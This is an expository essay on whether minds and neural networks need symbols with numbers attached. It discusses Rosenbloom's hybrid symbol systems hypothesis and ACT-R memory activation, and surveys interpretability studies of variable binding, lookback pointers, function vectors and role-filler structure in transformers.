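Classical symbol systems manipulate tokens, while neural networks compute with numbers. Many systems combine the two by attaching a number to a symbol or expression and letting it affect how the system processes that symbol or expression. Rosenbloom calls such symbols *hybrid*. In the Common Model of Cognition, which he helped develop, the symbols and expressions are the data, and the attached numbers are *quantitative metadata*.

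Whether a number is metadata depends on what uses it. Suppose a library's record for *The Waste Land* contains the year 1922 and a count of how often people have borrowed the book. The year is data because it is information for readers. If the search software uses the count to decide which books to list first, the count is metadata. The Common Model allows both kinds of number, but only metadata makes a symbol hybrid.

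Newell and Simon's definition doesn't include metadata for expressions. An expression stays in memory until something changes or deletes it, and one a program used a second ago has no advantage over one it last used a year ago. Human memory works differently, and psychologists' models of it were among the first symbolic systems to rely heavily on numbers attached to symbols.

### How a number decides what someone remembers

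ACT-R is a cognitive architecture that psychologists use to model memory and skill. Each item in its memory for facts has a *base activation*, which depends on when the system has used the item:

> base activation = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + … + tₙ^−0.5)

Each t is the number of seconds since one of the uses, and ln is the natural logarithm. Raising t to the power −0.5 means dividing 1 by the square root of t, so a use 4 seconds ago contributes 1/2 and a use 100 seconds ago contributes 1/10.

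Suppose a waiter takes an order for salad from table six and doesn't think about it again. The diner then asks for soup instead, and the waiter repeats the new order to the diner, to a colleague and to himself. A hundred seconds after the first order, his memory contains:

| Expression | Seconds since each use | Sum | Base activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table six wants soup | 1, 4, 16 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 | 0.56 |
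| Table six wants salad | 100 | 0.1 | −2.30 |

When the cook asks what table six wants, both expressions fit the question. ACT-R retrieves the one with the higher activation, so the waiter answers "soup". Activation affects only which expression ACT-R retrieves, not what either one stands for.

If the waiter doesn't think about either order for the next hour, the activations fall to about −3.00 and −4.11. The gap shrinks from 2.86 to 1.11, because all four uses are now about an hour old and it hardly matters which was the most recent. The remaining gap is mostly due to the waiter having used one expression three times and the other once. The formula therefore reflects both recency and frequency, and its designers meant it to track how likely someone is to need an item again.

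ACT-R adds two amounts to the base activation. One depends on how closely the item is associated with whatever the person is attending to. The other is random, so the waiter will occasionally say "salad". Activation also affects speed, and other things being equal, retrieving the salad order at the moment shown in the table would take 17.5 times as long as retrieving the soup order. If an item's activation falls below a threshold, retrieval fails even though the item is still in memory. Newell and Simon's definition doesn't provide this way of forgetting.

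ACT-R treats skills similarly. Each rule for acting has a number called its *utility*, which rises when using the rule leads to success. When several rules fit a situation, ACT-R usually applies the one with the highest utility.

### The record of systems with numbers

Nils Nilsson, who defended Newell and Simon on grounding in 2007, also considered the objection that much of intelligence isn't symbolic. As Rosenbloom summarises it, Nilsson's answer was to include numbers, making the systems hybrid. This is sensible, but it changes Newell and Simon's hypothesis instead of defending it.

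One could reply that classical symbol systems need no change because they are universal and can already carry out any numerical calculation, as digital computers do. Rosenbloom accepts this but points out that Newell and Simon also relied on the success of existing symbolic programs as evidence. Since then, systems that use probabilities or activations have done better at many tasks that call for intelligence, so the success of purely symbolic programs is no longer compelling evidence that symbols are enough on their own. That leaves only the argument from universality.

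Probabilities can help a program choose between possible explanations. Suppose a program contains the expressions "measles causes rashes" and "allergies cause rashes", and a patient has a rash. The expressions alone provide no basis for preferring either explanation. Now suppose that one person in 10,000 has measles and 95 per cent of them have a rash, while one person in 50 has an allergy and a quarter of them have a rash. Measles then accounts for about 1 rash per 10,000 people and allergies for about 50. The program should therefore favour an allergy, even though a person with measles is more likely to have a rash than a person with an allergy.

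*Probabilistic graphical models* apply this kind of reasoning to many variables at once. They represent the variables as nodes in a diagram and the direct dependencies between them as links, with probabilities attached. Rosenbloom regards these models as classical symbol systems with probabilities added. Their success suggests that symbols need numbers attached to them, but not that a system could do without symbols. Neural networks are a bigger problem for Newell and Simon's view, because they may work without classical symbols at all.

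### Why simulating the numbers may be too slow

The Common Model provides an argument based on time, which is more secure than one based on a track record because a track record can change. The mind it describes works in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. Suppose a memory holds 1,000 items, each with three past uses, and the mind has to work out their activations by ordinary symbolic steps, spending one cycle on each use. It would need 3,000 cycles, or about two and a half minutes, before the waiter could answer the cook.

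Under the Common Model, therefore, classical symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence in principle, but not when time scales matter. If a mind must do statistical processing as quickly as symbolic processing, it can't build the statistical processing out of many symbolic steps, so the numbers have to be part of its fixed architecture.

Touretzky (1993), in *The Hearts of Symbols*, had made a similar complaint about appeals to universality. In the theory of computation, all universal ways of representing things with symbols are equivalent. Touretzky called this equivalence irrelevant to cognitive science because it ignores what neurons can implement, how fast a mind has to respond and how limited its resources are. He concluded that not every notion of a symbol will do.

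The time-scale argument is good, but it shows only that the arithmetic can't be done with the same symbols, and at the same speed, as the waiter's thoughts about soup. It doesn't rule out doing the arithmetic with other symbols that are processed faster. ACT-R itself runs on digital computers, which calculate activations by manipulating strings of bits. Bits are symbols too, and a computer handles them quickly enough not to delay the waiter. A defender of Newell and Simon could therefore say that a mind consists of a slow symbol system running on a fast one.

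The argument also holds only if statistical processing has to be this fast. For memory, this is quite plausible. People usually answer questions like the cook's within about a second, and even these quick answers depend partly on how recently and how often they have used the fact.

### Two hybrid hypotheses

Rosenbloom proposes two hypotheses. The Hybrid Symbol Systems Hypothesis is meant to replace Newell and Simon's:

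> Hybrid symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action.

The Hybrid Cognitive Architectures Hypothesis concerns the fixed structures and processes that make up a mind:

> Hybrid symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for cognitive architectures.

To show why he needs both, he compares the second with a hypothesis that nobody had stated, the claim that *classical* symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for cognitive architectures. The four possibilities are:

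| | For general intelligent action | For cognitive architectures |
|---|---|---|
| **Classical symbol systems** | Sufficient in principle, because they are universal. Neural networks put necessity in doubt. | Not sufficient, because of the time-scale argument. Whether they are necessary is an open question. |
| **Hybrid symbol systems** | Necessary and sufficient, on the evidence so far. | Necessary and sufficient, on the evidence so far. |

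If some classical symbol system could be generally intelligent, then so could some hybrid system, since adding numbers to symbols needn't take anything away. That would be enough for Rosenbloom's sufficiency claim, which requires only that *some* hybrid systems be sufficient. His necessity claim doesn't follow from the classical one in the same way, because even if every intelligent system had to contain symbols, those symbols might not need numbers attached. To support necessity, he relies on the claim that neural networks are hybrid symbol systems, which would make their success evidence for his hypothesis.

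The entries in the first column of the table seem to be in tension. If a classical symbol system is sufficient for general intelligence in principle, then a system could be intelligent without any attached numbers, and hybrid systems wouldn't be necessary. Rosenbloom could answer that the classical system would have to simulate the numbers, and would therefore have them at a higher level of description. This answer works if intelligence always requires quantities, but universality doesn't show that it does. The second hypothesis avoids the problem because a system that simulates its numbers too slowly doesn't count as an adequate architecture.

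Both hypotheses are empirical, and Rosenbloom mentions one way they could fail. Some people, including the physicist Roger Penrose, think intelligence may depend on quantum effects, which even hybrid systems might not capture.

### Eighteen nodes and forty-five links

Rosenbloom argues that neural networks are hybrid symbol systems by analysing a very small network. Its task comes from experiments on *paired associates*, in which people learn pairs of words and then produce the second word when they see the first. The network has an input layer of six nodes, two middle layers of three nodes each, and an output layer of six nodes. Every node links to every node in the next layer, for a total of 45 links. Each node has an activation, and each link has a weight.

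A separate encoding process turns the first word into six numbers, which become the activations of the input nodes. It may assign the numbers at random, as long as it always gives the same word the same numbers. Another process outside the network decodes the activations of the output nodes into the second word.

In between, the network repeats one calculation. Suppose the input activations are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the links from these nodes to a particular middle node have the weights 0.5, −0.2, 0.4, −0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each link multiplies its activation by its weight, and the middle node adds the results:

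> 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 − 0.6 + 0 + 0 = 0.3

The node then converts the sum into an activation that isn't simply proportional to it. A common method replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so the activation here is 0.3. If the third input had been 0 instead of 1, the sum would have been −0.1 and the activation 0.

On Rosenbloom's analysis, the parts of the network have the following roles:

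| Part | Attached quantity | What it designates |
|---|---|---|
| 6 input nodes | an activation each | nothing individually, but together they designate the first word |
| 45 links | a weight each | the process of multiplying an activation by the weight |
| 6 middle nodes | an activation each | the process of adding the inputs and transforming the sum |
| 6 output nodes | an activation each | the same process of adding and transforming |

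His example of an input word is "Allen". The six input nodes, *with their activations*, form an expression that designates a structure with one place for each letter. The symbols in this structure designate letters of the alphabet, and the whole word designates Allen Newell. The network's calculations use only the six numbers, not the word.

Nothing after the input layer designates an object. Rosenbloom thinks this fits the intuition that a network has no fixed meanings inside it. He admits that it may seem surprising for the output nodes, which one might expect to designate the second word, but on his analysis only the later decoding process connects them with a word. This seems a little arbitrary, since the decoder can map the output numbers to a word just as reliably as the encoder mapped a word to the input numbers.

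Nodes are composed in two ways: nodes in the same layer combine into a vector, and a link combines two nodes from neighbouring layers. Both forms are fixed before the network receives any words. The network always has the same eighteen nodes in the same arrangement, and only the numbers change, whereas a Lisp program can build a list it has never built before.

This makes "metadata" an odd name for the activations. If we removed the numbers from the waiter's memory, it would still contain the expressions "table six wants soup" and "table six wants salad", though he wouldn't know which to use. The network's input without its activations would be the same six nodes for every word, because only the activations distinguish one word from another. Rosenbloom recognises this, and says that a hybrid symbol can designate by means of its data and metadata together. But the network's activations encode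 the content, whereas base activation in ACT-R affects only how easily the system can retrieve it.

It is also unclear why the nodes *designate* the process of adding and transforming. The symbol 40 in the small memory described earlier led the machine to a procedure stored elsewhere, but a middle node doesn't lead anywhere. In a network made of physical units, the node does the adding, as a kettle boils water without designating boiling. In ordinary software, a program usually calculates a whole layer at once, and nothing stored for an individual node specifies how to process it. One can still say the node designates the process, but this adds little to saying the process happens there.

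Smolensky, in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gives nearly the opposite account of similar networks. He holds that their numerical variables stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use to describe a task. On the traditional view of such networks, each node represents one of these tiny features, and symbols appear only as patterns across many nodes. Smolensky therefore thinks a node represents something but is too small to be a symbol, while Rosenbloom counts each node as a symbol even though he thinks it stands for nothing. They could agree about every number in the network and still disagree about this. Rosenbloom sees it as an advantage that his account doesn't have to settle whether neural networks contain symbols in the traditional sense, a question he thinks nobody can resolve without more evidence.

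### The objection that everything becomes a symbol

If a node that stands for nothing is a symbol, it may be unclear what isn't. The same worry arose thirty years earlier about ALVINN, a network that the computer scientist Dean Pomerleau had trained to steer a van using camera images. ALVINN turned each image into a steering direction and had no plans, rules or sentences.

Vera and Simon nevertheless counted it as a symbol system. In their account, a sensory pattern can directly trigger a pattern that designates a movement, much as a stimulus triggers a response in behaviourist psychology. A network that turns pictures of a road into steering movements seems to fit this description.

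Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994), in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, replied that Vera and Simon were forcing ALVINN into an "already bulging symbolist tent" and had stretched the physical symbol system hypothesis too far. The hypothesis is interesting only if some systems aren't symbol systems. If every signal that influences behaviour is a symbol, any system that acts on its surroundings must contain symbols, and we learn almost nothing about intelligence from the claim that intelligent systems contain them.

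Touretzky had already proposed a stricter test, which defines symbols as things that combine to produce systematic representations. He applied it to a model by Terry Regier that learned spatial words such as "above" and "into" from simple cartoons. The model learned "above" as a set of *soft constraints*, only some of which need to hold in any given case. One was that a line between the centres of the two objects should be roughly vertical. The model output 1 whenever it detected the relation. Touretzky thought this was a good account of how people could learn such concepts from examples, but that the model contained no symbols, because nothing in it combined "above" with anything else.

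He didn't object to symbols themselves, but he suspected that classical AI had run into difficulties because it used the wrong kind. He doubted that the symbols in people's heads were like the atoms of Lisp, which programs mostly copy and combine. People also extend symbols by analogy. In everyday conversation, he wrote, "heart" hardly ever refers to the organ, and people have no trouble understanding "the heart of the argument" or "artichoke hearts". Some neural networks had suggested other possibilities. In one, by Jeffrey Elman, a symbol was a cluster of points in a continuous space, and its representation varied with the context. The quantities in these symbols are part of the symbol itself, not a label attached to a fixed atom.

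Rosenbloom's definition covers more systems than Vera and Simon's because his symbols don't have to designate anything. Under his definition, ALVINN, Regier's model and any other network with distinct nodes and activations are hybrid symbol systems. It is hard to think of a computer program that doesn't count, since programs store values in distinct places, and we can treat the places as symbols and the values as quantities.

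The objection therefore still applies to the hybrid hypothesis where symbols are concerned. The claim that an intelligent computational system must contain distinct atoms is nearly empty. This also weakens the evidence from neural networks, because their success supports the hypothesis only in the sense that the success of almost any program would.

The claim about *quantities*, which the word "hybrid" adds to the hypothesis, has more content than the claim about symbol systems. It implies that nobody will build an adequate cognitive architecture without attaching numbers to its symbols. A purely symbolic architecture that matched human memory and skill at human speed would refute it. ACT-R and the time-scale argument support it by giving specific reasons to think such an architecture would fail.

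Rosenbloom's reply draws on his memoir, where he connects his method of definition with a maxim of looking for similarities before considering differences. On this view, the interesting claims are narrower ones about which kinds of symbol an intelligent system needs. That is a reasonable way to organise research, but the narrower claims must then explain what Newell and Simon expected their hypothesis to explain.

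### A narrower claim about board games

One of these narrower claims concerns composition. In 2023 Rosenbloom wrote that no neural network had yet solved combinatorial board games without explicit search. He cited TD-Gammon, which plays backgammon, and AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go. By "solved" he must mean something like "played extremely well", because neither program computed the result of perfect play.

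A program that searches builds a representation of the position after each possible move, then after each possible reply, and so on. It therefore composes new expressions as it runs, which a network like the eighteen-node one can't do. If games such as chess required search, that would be evidence that some intelligent behaviour needs classical composition.

The remark was already doubtful when he made it, and it is now out of date. In 2022 DeepMind's program DeepNash, which doesn't use search, reached the level of human experts at Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of their opponent's pieces. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play chess. It scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without looking ahead. In fast online games against people, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster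 level.

Search still contributed to the chess result. The network learned from ten million games with moves scored by Stockfish, a conventional chess program that calculates its scores by searching. Arguably, the network's weights stored the results of a great deal of search. Programs that search while they play are also still stronger. But DeepNash learned by playing against itself rather than from a program that searches. A system can therefore play a complicated board game at an expert level without building a tree of possible positions, though building one usually helps.

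### Symbols as descriptions of thought

The researchers discussed so far in this section disagree about whether symbols need numbers, but they all treat symbols as possible building blocks of a mind. Silver and Mitchell reject this assumption in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*. They think that thought consists of processes below the level of symbols, and that symbols are critical to intelligence because they *characterise* these processes.

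Silver and Mitchell use "symbol" for a mark, sign or object that refers to a concept, such as the word "peach" or a company's logo. When someone reads "peach", the brain first produces activity that encodes the string of letters, which they call a *symrep*, and then activity that encodes the concept of a peach, which they call a *conrep*. When someone sees an actual peach, the brain encodes the concept more directly, and may then encode the word. Silver and Mitchell draw on brain imaging studies of when these two kinds of activity occur.

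They propose an architecture with one neural network for concepts and another for symbols. In the concept network, similar *meanings* have similar patterns of activity, so the pattern for "peach" should be close to the pattern for "plum". In the symbol network, similar *appearances* have similar patterns, so "peach" should be close to "beach". Each network receives signals from the senses and information about the current goal, and uses recent activity in the other network as context. Because goals affect perception, these agents to some extent see what they want to see.

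In this account, symbols let people explain their thinking to themselves and to others, and also limit what people infer and learn. For example, someone who knows the words "peach" and "plum" has a reason to look for differences between the fruits that a person with only one word for both might ignore. Silver and Mitchell conjecture that people first used symbols to communicate with each other, and that symbols became central to human intelligence when people began using them to communicate with themselves.

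Rosenbloom treats a symbol as a node with a quantity attached to it. Silver and Mitchell instead hold that a pattern of numbers *encodes* a word such as "peach", and that the brain or network works on that pattern. In their view, a node isn't a symbol, and no number is attached to the word itself. They would therefore agree with Rosenbloom that intelligence needs quantities, but not that it is made of symbols with quantities attached.

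Silver and Mitchell's own examples make it hard to maintain that symbols are never building blocks. Their network for symbols can combine "fish" and "ing" to get "fishing", and can go from 7 × 9 to 63. Someone who multiplies 47 by 89 on paper uses 7 × 9 = 63 as one step, writes down the 3, carries the 6, and uses both in later steps. Circuits carry out every step of a classical program, and nobody concludes from this that the program isn't made of symbols. So even if neural activity carries out every step of the multiplication, that doesn't show that the steps aren't made of symbols. Silver and Mitchell's account is more convincing for recognising a peach than for long multiplication, where the person is thinking with the same symbols that explain the thinking.

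## Whether neural networks contain symbols

Someone who multiplies 47 by 89 on paper leaves every digit on the page. A neural network that gives the answer 4183 leaves only a mass of activations. Rosenbloom counts each node as a symbol whatever its activation does, but that tells us little about how the network got the answer. The other accounts ask for more, and between them they suggest four things that researchers can look for inside a trained network and might fail to find:

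- Distinct atoms: internal states that fall into separate types, so that one token of a type works as well as another.
- Access: a state that leads the network to content stored somewhere else, as an address does for Newell and Simon.
- A trigger for a process: a pattern that makes the network carry out a particular operation, which is roughly what Newell and Simon call interpretation.
- Reusable combination: parts that keep their identity when they move to new positions, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required.

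A network could pass all four tests without any of its states referring to the outside world.

### Same answers, different mechanisms

According to the essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a language model recently found a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for almost 90 years. Mathematicians do this kind of work with symbols, but the model's success doesn't show that it has symbols inside it, because networks can give the same answers for different reasons.

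Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, demonstrate this with a simple task. Each prompt contains a complete example of a pattern and the start of another. After "dog pen dog cup sky", the right answer is "cup", because the example ends by repeating its first word (the ABA rule). After "dog pen pen cup sky", the right answer is "sky", because the example ends by repeating its second word (the ABB rule). The real prompts used arbitrary tokens in place of these words.

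Li and Webb trained networks on this task. They averaged a network's activity at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts, and separately over 1,000 ABB prompts. They then took a new ABA prompt and added the difference between the two averages to the activity at its third word, without changing the words. If the network uses a general representation of the rule, it should now answer as if the rule were ABB. The *flip rate* is how often this happens.

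With a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules, the networks reached 95 per cent accuracy and had a flip rate of only 5 per cent. With ten rules and the same vocabulary, the flip rate was 95 per cent. When Li and Webb kept training small-vocabulary networks long after the networks had mastered the task, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. So a network can change how it solves a task with hardly any change in its score.

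In another experiment, they gave some words fixed roles during training, so that a word might occur only as A. When all the words had fixed roles instead of none, the flip rate fell from 98 per cent to almost zero, while accuracy on similar prompts stayed near the maximum. They seem to have measured the flip rate on prompts with the roles reversed, so it isn't strictly comparable with the accuracy figure. Still, networks with small vocabularies and fixed roles gave wrong answers when the roles were reversed, as one would expect if they had learned which words go where instead of the rule.

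A low flip rate doesn't prove that a network has no symbols, since the network might represent the rule at another position or in a form that the averages miss. Even a high flip rate doesn't reveal the whole mechanism. Li and Webb also trained a plain network without attention, the component that lets transformers move information between words. It reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs, but they don't know how it works inside.

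### Names, numbers and roles as atoms

A transformer has a vector for each token in its text at each layer. Its *attention heads* copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens into those of later ones. To test a hypothesis about what part of a network's activity does, researchers can run the network on two texts and transplant that part from one run into the other. If the answer changes as predicted, the transplanted part probably has the hypothesized function.

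Transplants are a good way to look for atoms, because they test whether one token can take another's place.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on made-up computer programs. Each program had sixteen lines that gave values to variables and a last line that asked for the value of one of them. A shortened program might look like this:

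```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, which is three steps from `z`. The real programs had chains of up to four steps, and other chains that did not affect the answer. The trained network was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time on programs that were not in its training data.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the network kept numbers and variable names in separate parts of its vectors. They found ten components that were especially good for predicting the number on a line, and 26 that were good for predicting the variable's name. In a two-dimensional plot, the states for different digits formed separate clusters by the end of training, and so did the states for different letters. Plots like this can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, so the experiments that transplanted components from one program to another are better evidence. Transplanting only the number components had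 the predicted effect 92.17 per cent of the time, and transplanting the name components had it 87.08 per cent of the time.

Numerals in a Lisp program would score 100 per cent. Some of the shortfall may come from the choice of components, which could miss part of what the network uses. But some may also reflect a real difference between neural networks and digital computers. A digital circuit restores a slightly wrong voltage to a clean 0 or 1, whereas nothing in a transformer's design makes it correct small errors in its vectors between layers.

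The same question arises for more abstract types, such as the A and B in the ABA rule. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looked for these types in Llama3-70B, a language model that answered 95 per cent of such problems correctly after two examples. The paper used pairs of prompts in which the same word ended an example but had role A in one prompt and role B in the other. Transplanting the output of certain attention heads in early layers from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the other rule's answer. Since the word was the same in both prompts, these heads must have carried information about its role.

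Yang and colleagues call them *symbol abstraction heads*. Heads in the middle layers then predict which role comes next, and heads in later layers find the word with that role. When the researchers disabled the most important heads of any of these kinds, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. They had to disable nearly all of the least important heads in the same layers to do as much damage.

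The similarity between the outputs of the symbol abstraction heads depended mainly on role, but the outputs also kept some information about the particular word. Yang and colleagues accept that these variables are not perfectly abstract, and suggest that this may be why the subject matter of a problem affects how well language models reason about it, as it does with people. In a classical system, by contrast, a variable called A contains no information about the word it currently stands for.

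### Pointers inside transformers

To answer the question about `z`, Wu's network has to get from a name to what an earlier line stored under it. Wu and colleagues traced how it does this by changing the 8 to another digit, running the network again and transplanting its activity one place at a time. The number's influence passed from the 8 to the `b` in `q = b`, then to the `q` in `z = q`, and then to the query. This resembles the small memory described earlier, where the 30 in cell 3 led to GREEN. One attention head took part in the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses the same lookup method.

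Following pointers is only one of the methods behind the network's near-perfect accuracy. Early in training, it guessed digits and was right about 12 per cent of the time. It then learned to pick the digit on the first or second line, which raised its accuracy to 56 per cent because longer chains often start there. Only later did it learn to follow chains, and it kept using the first-line shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the network usually still moved the number straight to the end of the program. In four-step chains, the researchers could no longer trace the number's influence after the second step.

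In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues found clearer evidence of pointers in a full-sized language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They gave it short stories in which two characters each fill a container. In a simplified version, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee". Prakash and colleagues thought the model first works out that the answer is the second drink and only then fetches the word.

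They tested this with another story in which Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is the *first* drink. They then copied the activity at the last token of this prompt into the run on the original story.

| Layers of the transplant | What the activity should contain | The model's new answer |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | a pointer to the first drink | beer |
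| after 56 | the word "tea" | tea |

"Beer" is the wrong answer to both prompts. It is hard to see why the transplant would produce it unless the activity in layers 34 to 52 contains something like "the first drink", which the model then looks up in the story in its current prompt. Prakash and colleagues ran 80 cases of each experiment, and the transplants after layer 56 had the predicted effect in all of them.

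This mechanism is called a *lookback*. The model puts one copy of some reference information beside the stored content, where it serves as an address, and another copy where the content will be needed, where it serves as a pointer. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and brings the content to the pointer's location. The model has no numbered memory cells, but Newell and Simon's account also allows access by search.

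But a lookback is much more limited than a classical symbol. Newell and Simon required that a symbol be able to designate any expression, while these stories needed only pointers to the first or second item. All 80 cases were also ones the model had answered correctly. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how retrieval by position fails as a text links more groups of items, and proposes that models also retrieve an item through the other words in its group or through a pointer from the item to itself. A Lisp program, by contrast, looks up the hundredth item in the same way as the second. Transformers also have a fixed number of layers, and each lookup seems to take at least one, which must limit how many they can do in a row before producing a word.

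### Patterns that trigger a process

Given a prompt containing "hot: cold", "tall: short" and "early:", a language model will usually continue with "late". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) averaged the outputs of a few important attention heads on prompts of this kind into a single vector. Adding this vector to the model's activity while it reads a new word can make it produce that word's opposite, even when the prompt contains no examples.

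The paper concludes that such vectors are "references to functions". This resembles procedural designation, because the vector seems to select an operation that the rest of the network then carries out, much as the 40 in cell 50 selected a procedure. The vector doesn't itself contain the opposite of every word. Adding it in the last layers has almost no effect, perhaps because too few layers remain to carry out the operation. Yang and colleagues found that the heads that predict the next role in the ABA task are largely the same heads that produce function vectors (the correlation between the two scores was 0.82).

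Later work makes function vectors look less like names of procedures. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that they encode both an operation and the format of the prompts they came from. Vectors taken from French prompts about opposites pushed models towards French answers, and vectors taken from multiple-choice prompts made an opening bracket more likely. A Lisp procedure's behaviour doesn't depend on where the programmer first used its name. The paper also describes *concept vectors*, which depend less on format and steer models more consistently.

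Function vectors also seem to come in degrees. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) finds that the vector for a prompt with several examples is close to a weighted sum of the vectors for the individual examples, with more weight on the informative ones. Unlike an address, such a vector combines evidence about which procedure is probably wanted.

Function vectors work better in some models than in others. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers twelve tasks and six models. In one task, which was to name a broader category, such as "animal" for "dog", adding the function vector produced the right answer 90.2 per cent of the time in a Gemma model but only 8.5 per cent in a Llama model. The paper attributes such differences to how good each model is at the task. This fits Newell and Simon's condition that interpretation requires the ability to run the designated process. *Just-in-time and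 distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports no success in steering Gemma3 models this way. In the models where function vectors worked, they tended to form only at the colon just before an answer.

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), a separate classifier could always tell which task a model was doing from its activity at a single position. Transplanting the activity at one position never transferred the task, but transplanting it at several positions did in 96 per cent of cases. The classifier's success shows that an observer could get the information from that position, but not that the model does.

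It is also unclear how much of the operation the vector contains. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) points out that experiments like these don't distinguish a fixed direction that marks a task from something that varies with the input, as the operation itself does. A fixed mark would be enough for procedural designation, since a procedure's name also stays the same whatever the input, but it would not be enough to support a claim to have found the procedure itself.

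### Moving a part to a new position

Smolensky designed his tensor products, which bind a filler to a role by multiplication, to build structure into a network. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), including Smolensky, asked whether ordinary networks develop the same structure without anyone building it in.

Their method starts with a guess about the roles, such as "subject noun" or "adjective describing the object". A program then finds vectors for the roles and fillers whose products add up as closely as possible to the network's own vectors. Finally, the researchers replace the network's vectors with these calculated ones and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

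They did this for GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI language model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python programming and English grammar. At every layer, they replaced its vectors for the changing parts of the input. With the best set of roles, the largest average loss of accuracy on any task was 2.36 percentage points.

The calculated vectors also let them edit one part of an input and leave the rest alone:

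| What the model read | The edit to its vectors | The model should respond as if it had read | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 + 3 × −4 | change 3 to 8 | −2 + 8 × −4 | 97.8 per cent |
| "The economists stopped the polite tourists" | move "polite" to the subject | "The polite economists stopped the tourists" | 98.0 per cent |

The 31 kinds of edit tried on GPT-OSS had an average success rate of 90.3 per cent. Moving a longer phrase, such as "near the gardener", was harder than moving an adjective and worked 89.2 per cent of the time.

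This bears on Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that the parts of a tensor product can't be causes because they aren't physically there. The edit to "polite" changes every number in the affected vectors, so no single place contains the word in its role. But subtracting one combination of word and role and adding another changes the model's behaviour just as moving the word would. Fodor and McLaughlin could still say that the whole vector is the cause, but it's no longer clear what they would mean by denying that its parts are causes too.

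A network could also pass this test if it had memorised a separate vector for every pairing of word and position. McCoy and colleagues checked for this by leaving out some pairings when they fitted their calculated vectors. For example, they might leave out every list with C in third place and then predict the vectors for lists that have it. If the network had stored each pairing separately, its vectors for C in other places would not help with this prediction, and guessing the positions of three such letters would be right only one time in six. The predictions did better than chance for almost all the networks, but not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

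The networks' training data presumably included these pairings, so the result concerns how they represent familiar combinations, not how they would handle new ones. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that a network may build systematic representations only for the combinations in its training data. If so, a network can have reusable parts and still lack the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought reusable parts would explain.

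### Exact symbols, approximate symbols or none

McCoy and colleagues distinguish between three positions. *Eliminativists* think that theories of the mind can do without symbols, which are at best a rough description of what networks do. *Implementationalists* think that a network can behave like a symbol system only by running one. *Limitivists*, including McCoy and colleagues, think that networks approach symbol systems without ever quite becoming them. Different findings would count against each:

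| Position | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Eliminativism | Editing symbol-like parts changes behaviour as predicted across many tasks, and removing those parts ruins performance |
| Implementationalism | A network behaves systematically, but its internal states fit no set of symbols, or fit only roughly in ways that help it |
| Limitivism | As networks get larger or train for longer, they perform better while their internal states fit symbols less well |

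The edits to GPT-OSS are a problem for eliminativism, at least on tasks like these. But the researchers chose tasks with an obvious structure and told their program which roles to look for, so an eliminativist could reasonably ask to see the same result for a conversation or a joke.

The case against implementationalism is weaker. McCoy and colleagues point out that their edits didn't always work, but an edit may fail because the calculated vectors are slightly wrong, even if the network's own symbols are exact.

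McCoy and colleagues have better evidence from another experiment, in which they trained a second network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's vector for the full stop at its end. The network reconstructed 71 per cent of complex sentences exactly from the vectors in one layer of GPT-OSS, and 96 per cent from the calculated vectors, which it had never seen in training. This suggests that GPT-OSS has a role-and-filler structure mixed with something else, which the calculation removes. McCoy and colleagues mostly call this other part noise, but they also suggest that deviations from exact symbols may help networks handle the fuzzier parts of language.

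Limitivism is the hardest to refute, because its supporters don't say which limit networks approach. McCoy and colleagues mention training, size, numerical precision and several other candidates. Unless supporters choose one, they can always say that a network that doesn't fit their view isn't close enough to the limit.

### Whether networks weaken the case for symbols in the mind

People combine ideas systematically, say things that nobody has said before and learn from a few examples. Researchers used to take these abilities as evidence that the mind has symbols, because for a long time only symbolic models had them too. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that neural networks now have similar abilities, and that the abilities are therefore no longer good evidence for symbols.

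Griffiths and colleagues point out that language models can write a proof that there are infinitely many primes as a Shakespearean poem, a combination unlikely to have appeared in the training data. About 67 per cent of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure found in no sentence of its training data. The comparison with people is weakest in learning from little data. People learn a language from perhaps 10 to 100 million words, while large language models use trillions. Griffiths and colleagues answer that networks can learn quickly from a few examples if they have first been trained on many small learning problems.

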